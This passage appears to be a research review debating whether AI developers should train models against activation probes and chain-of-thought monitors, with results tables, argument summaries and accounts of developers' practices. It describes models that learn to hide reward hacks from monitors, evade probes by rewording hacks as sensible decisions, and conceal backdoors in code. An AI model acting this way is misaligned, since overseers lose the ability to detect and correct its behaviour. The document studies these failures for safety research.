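| DPO, pairs chosen by the text classifier | 11% | None | 0.866 | 0.770 |
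| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22 to 23% of replies were toxic. DPO reduced this with either kind of judge, and the probes used to choose the pairs remained accurate. The attached penalty slightly lowered the accuracy of the probes it used, and refitted probes did nearly as well as the ones used in training, or better. This fits the pattern in the larger experiments, but it was a mild test because the penalty had little effect on toxicity.

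Surprisingly, probes did worse after training with the text classifier than after training with probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when a probe is used to choose the preference pairs, DPO may preserve the features that probe uses. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because they ran each method only once. They also measured toxicity on only 100 comments, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

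A linear probe could do better on the trained model than the refitted probes' AUROC of 0.770, because the held-out probes were also linear and reached 0.866 on the same model. The refitted probes probably had too few or too noisy examples to match that.

### What a refitted probe needs

To refit a probe, a developer needs labelled examples of the behaviour and the changed model's activations on them. The easier way to get these is to store labelled texts before training and run them through the model again afterwards. The labels still apply because the text is the same. Fel and colleagues used this method in both of their main experiments.

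Stored texts contain only the kinds of hack the developer already had. If the policy has since learned to write a different kind, a probe refitted on the old texts may miss it, just as the original probe would. The developer could instead collect new rollouts from the changed model, but a program, a judge or a person would have to label them without relying on the suspect probe. Developers often use probes because such labels are expensive or unreliable.

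Successful training also makes new examples scarce. At a cheating rate of 0.4%, the highest among the penalised policies in the chess test, a developer would have to label about 25,000 rollouts to find 100 cheats. The developer needs some labelled examples even to discover that the original probe has failed, because low scores could mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that the probe no longer detects it.

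## Should a signal used for oversight be used for training?

A developer who puts a probe in the reward uses the same probe to train the model and to check it. Critics argue that this ruins the probe as a check, and defenders reply that the developer can keep other checks out of training. Both sides want to keep some measure out of training, but they disagree about whether that measure stays reliable when training targets a similar one.

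### The argument for a ban

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, set out the rule in March 2025. A model produces its output by some internal method, and a tool reads that method. Developers may train on the output, but never on the method or on what the tool reports. He counts a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, as part of the method. The rule therefore covers judges that read this reasoning as well as probes. The argument has four steps:

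1. A good output can come from honest work or from a hack that the grader missed, and the developer needs the tool to tell them apart.
2. A penalty on the tool's reading rewards the model for dropping the misbehaviour, but equally for continuing it in a form that the tool misses.
3. Both changes lower the reading, so a low reading no longer tells the developer which one happened.
4. Any misbehaviour that remains is the kind the tool can't detect.

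Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, put it this way in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

Experimental evidence supports the third step. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes runs that differed only in random seed. The monitor gave the same low reading in runs with little hacking and in runs that consisted almost entirely of hacking.

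The second step doesn't establish that a model will learn to hide its hacks rather than stop hacking, and thezvi himself notes that fooling a monitor is harder for a model than stopping. When Baker and colleagues put a judge of the chain of thought in the reward, the model at first became more capable without hacking more. Later in training, it learned to leave the hacks out of its reasoning. The judge couldn't see the model's code edits or tool calls. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reports an objection from Josh Levy that this made hiding the easiest solution, because the model could keep the hack and change only its written reasoning.

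The blog post extends the ban to indirect uses of the tool. If a monitor reveals a hack and the developer fixes the bug behind it, the model can still use the hacks that the monitor missed. Baker and colleagues acknowledged this risk but found no evidence of it. Taken literally, the extended ban would make a detector almost useless, since a developer who finds a hack has to change something.

Repeated training against a detector may matter more than any single round. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection. Each round creates new bad behaviours and the detector removes the ones it catches, so the ones it misses build up. The post proposes that developers evaluate the last version of the model from before such training, trust the new version no more than that one, and keep both equally available to the public. *When should we train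 against a scheming monitor?* likewise describes training on flagged examples from one saved version of a model as safer than training on examples from many.

### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the study by Wong and colleagues, defends work on these methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations. Activations might also help developers specify goals that depend on things outputs can't show, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching.

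He also questions how much there is to lose, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector based on activations and considers the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards experimental. He claims only that researchers should find out what these methods do, not that developers should use them on frontier models.

Nanda is more worried about some methods than others:

| Choice | Less worrying | More worrying | His reason |
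|---|---|---|---|
| How the score enters training | As a number in the reward | With gradients passing through it | Gradients show training how to break the probe |
| What happens to the probe | It stays frozen | The developer keeps retraining it | Retraining may produce a model that no probe can read |
| How else the model can succeed | A good alternative is easy to learn | The model has to defeat the probe | Training usually takes the easiest route |
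| What the signal targets | A skill or style, such as tidier code | Safety | Training on safety signals is more likely to damage audits |

The experiments described earlier support the first and third rows. Attached penalties damaged the original probe more, and hacking was rarer where honest work earned more reward.

The second row is more doubtful. A commenter objected that a model that has moved a concept to a new linear direction once will probably do so again, so another refit should work too. Nanda replied that repeated refitting creates pressure for the model to become harder to read in general. Fel and colleagues found evidence for both views, since frequent updates produced a nonlinear encoding in their small network but not in their language models.

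The last row gives little guidance on reward hacking, because Nanda counts preventing it as both a safety goal and a capability. He thinks training against it might damage a developer's ability to detect deception in general.

Nanda expects little immediate risk, partly because frontier companies would find it hard to add activations to their training systems. One commenter disagreed, estimating that this would take a few days at most. A commenter also noted that many reward models already compute their score with a linear layer on their final activations, which is effectively a probe, and that interpretability still seems to work. But a reward model is normally a separate network that stays fixed while the policy trains, so this precedent supports probing a separate, frozen model more than it supports penalizing the policy's own activations.

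In his reply to Nanda, Bronson Schoen argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought for problems, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations, but one who trains on activations has nothing further to check. He also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes models to hide problems, which he considers the wrong burden of proof.

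Nanda answered that researchers can use many tools to study activations. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes may still work, and so may *activation oracles*, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He added that critics would have to show that training had broken a previously useful tool.

Steven Byrnes (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026) takes a position between the two. He agrees with the ban for straightforward training of language models, but would consider an exception when the reward can't directly change what the tool reads. His example is human compassion. Believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, but on his account the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, so the bad feeling doesn't directly rewrite the belief.

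A frozen reader resembles this arrangement and shares a weakness that Byrnes concedes. If a deceptive plan happened to escape the detector, the reward would still reinforce it.

### Keeping a measure in reserve

A common compromise is to allow training on any measure as long as developers hold out another that doesn't fail in the same cases. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends dividing the available measures between training and evaluation.

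MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* uses a simple calculation to show the benefit of keeping a test out of training. Suppose 10% of a developer's training plans would produce an aligned model (one that does what the developer intends), and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the developer penalises failure during training, and models can easily learn to fool the test, all 100 pass and only 10% of them are aligned.

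Adding a second test with the same accuracy shows why correlation matters:

| What the developer does | Share of accepted models that are aligned |
|---|---|
| Trains on test A and uses no other test | 10% |
| Trains on A, then checks with B, which always agrees with A | 10% |
| Trains on A, then checks with B, whose errors are independent of A's | 50% |
| Keeps both tests out of training, then checks with both, with independent errors | 90% |

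MacDermott's example assumes that training on a test never makes a model better, but some of the probe penalties described earlier did stop the hacking. If training on A raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, then 90% of the models that passed B would again be aligned. The developer would need about two training runs for each accepted model, compared with about eleven if it kept both tests out of training, and that saving could be decisive for large models.

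Keeping a test out of training doesn't make a poor test reliable. MacDermott notes that if 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely as misaligned models to pass, only about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned.

Training on several measures at once can also make evasion harder. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to evade detection when it trained against a monitor of either the code alone or the full transcript. When it trained against both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped it succeed undetected. However, a developer who trains on more measures has fewer left for the final check.

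Whether two measures will fail together is hard to predict. They might miss the same hacks from the start, or they might miss different ones until training degrades both. A developer can check for the first case by comparing their errors on stored rollouts. The second case depends on hacks and activations that training hasn't produced yet, and measuring it once they exist requires reliable labels from a third source.

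### Are probes easier to hold out than text monitors?

Defenders of probe penalties argue that probes are easier to keep independent than judges of the chain of thought. Developers can fit spare probes on different examples and layers, then fit new ones after training. But if a step of reasoning disappears from the text, no judge that reads only the text can recover it.

The refitted probes in Countdown support this argument. Judges seem harder to replace, because those in Wong and colleagues' study tended to lose accuracy together. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks* found that a Qwen3-4B model trained against a chain-of-thought monitor also hid its hacking on tasks it wasn't trained on.

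The evidence that spare probes fitted before training remain reliable is weaker. Wong and colleagues found no drift at an early layer, but the original probes lost accuracy across most of the network in Fel and colleagues' long runs. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* also cites two 2025 studies in which evasion carried over to probes the model had never been trained against.

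Probes and text monitors aren't independent of each other either. In preliminary experiments, Yudelson (2026), *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against*, found that training against a language-model monitor sometimes degraded a deception probe, and that training against the probe sometimes degraded the monitor. But Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to make their chain of thought more informative about their output, and both text monitors and activation probes became better at predicting unsafe behaviour.

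The claim therefore holds best for new probes that the developer fits after training, using labels they can trust. It also compares probes only with judges of written reasoning, not with programs that check the model's code or files.

### What developers say they do

Developers' public commitments mostly concern the chain of thought. In its September 2026 post on safety cases, OpenAI says that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during RL. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else being equal, companies avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It also recommends that they publish tests of how well others can monitor their models' reasoning.

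Companies have not always kept this reasoning from graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed chains of thought to Anthropic's oversight signal and went unnoticed for a long time. The error affected several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Opus 4's chains of thought were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

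OpenAI also graded chains of thought by accident, then investigated the consequences. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood accepts that the evidence rules out a huge and obvious effect. But an effect too small for OpenAI's methods to detect could still have seriously damaged monitoring.

When a model is trained on its outputs alone, hiding the chain of thought from graders only partly protects it from the effects of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And if such reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning.

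We can't tell from these statements whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind puts activation scores in the reward, and they contain no promise to keep such scores out. The closest evidence comes from Nanda, who said that developers currently train on behaviour, avoid training on the chain of thought, and don't bother with activations. He also said he would be very surprised if frontier companies began to train on activations soon.

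Goodfire openly advocates such training. Its *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability to predict what a model will learn from each piece of data and to change what it learns during training.

### Which loss would cost more?

At present, developers would probably lose more oversight if the chain of thought became unreadable than if a probe stopped working. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested how often monitors caught agents secretly working on a side task. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often without the summaries.

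People can also read a chain of thought and judge it for themselves, whereas they can use a probe score only if they trust the probe. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals may not persuade people to take expensive action, though developers could still use it to improve their methods. A broken probe is easier to replace if the developer has labelled examples.

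But the balance could change. The Frontier Model Forum warns that monitoring the chain of thought won't catch harms that need no complex reasoning, and that advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted by thezvi, expects researchers to find that models perform better when they do part of their thinking in vectors instead of words. Activations would then be the main record of that thinking, and a developer who had trained against probes might have no reliable way to read it.

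Training against a probe can also make the policy's text less reliable for oversight, because semantic evasion changes what the policy writes. Taufeeque and colleagues found policies that presented their hacks as reasonable engineering decisions, which could mislead a person as well as a probe.

Training on an internal signal is easiest to justify for hacks that leave a trace in files or test results, because a developer can check for these hacks without relying on the probe or the model's explanation. It is hardest to justify for deception about a model's aims, since the model may behave well throughout testing and the only evidence may be in its activations.
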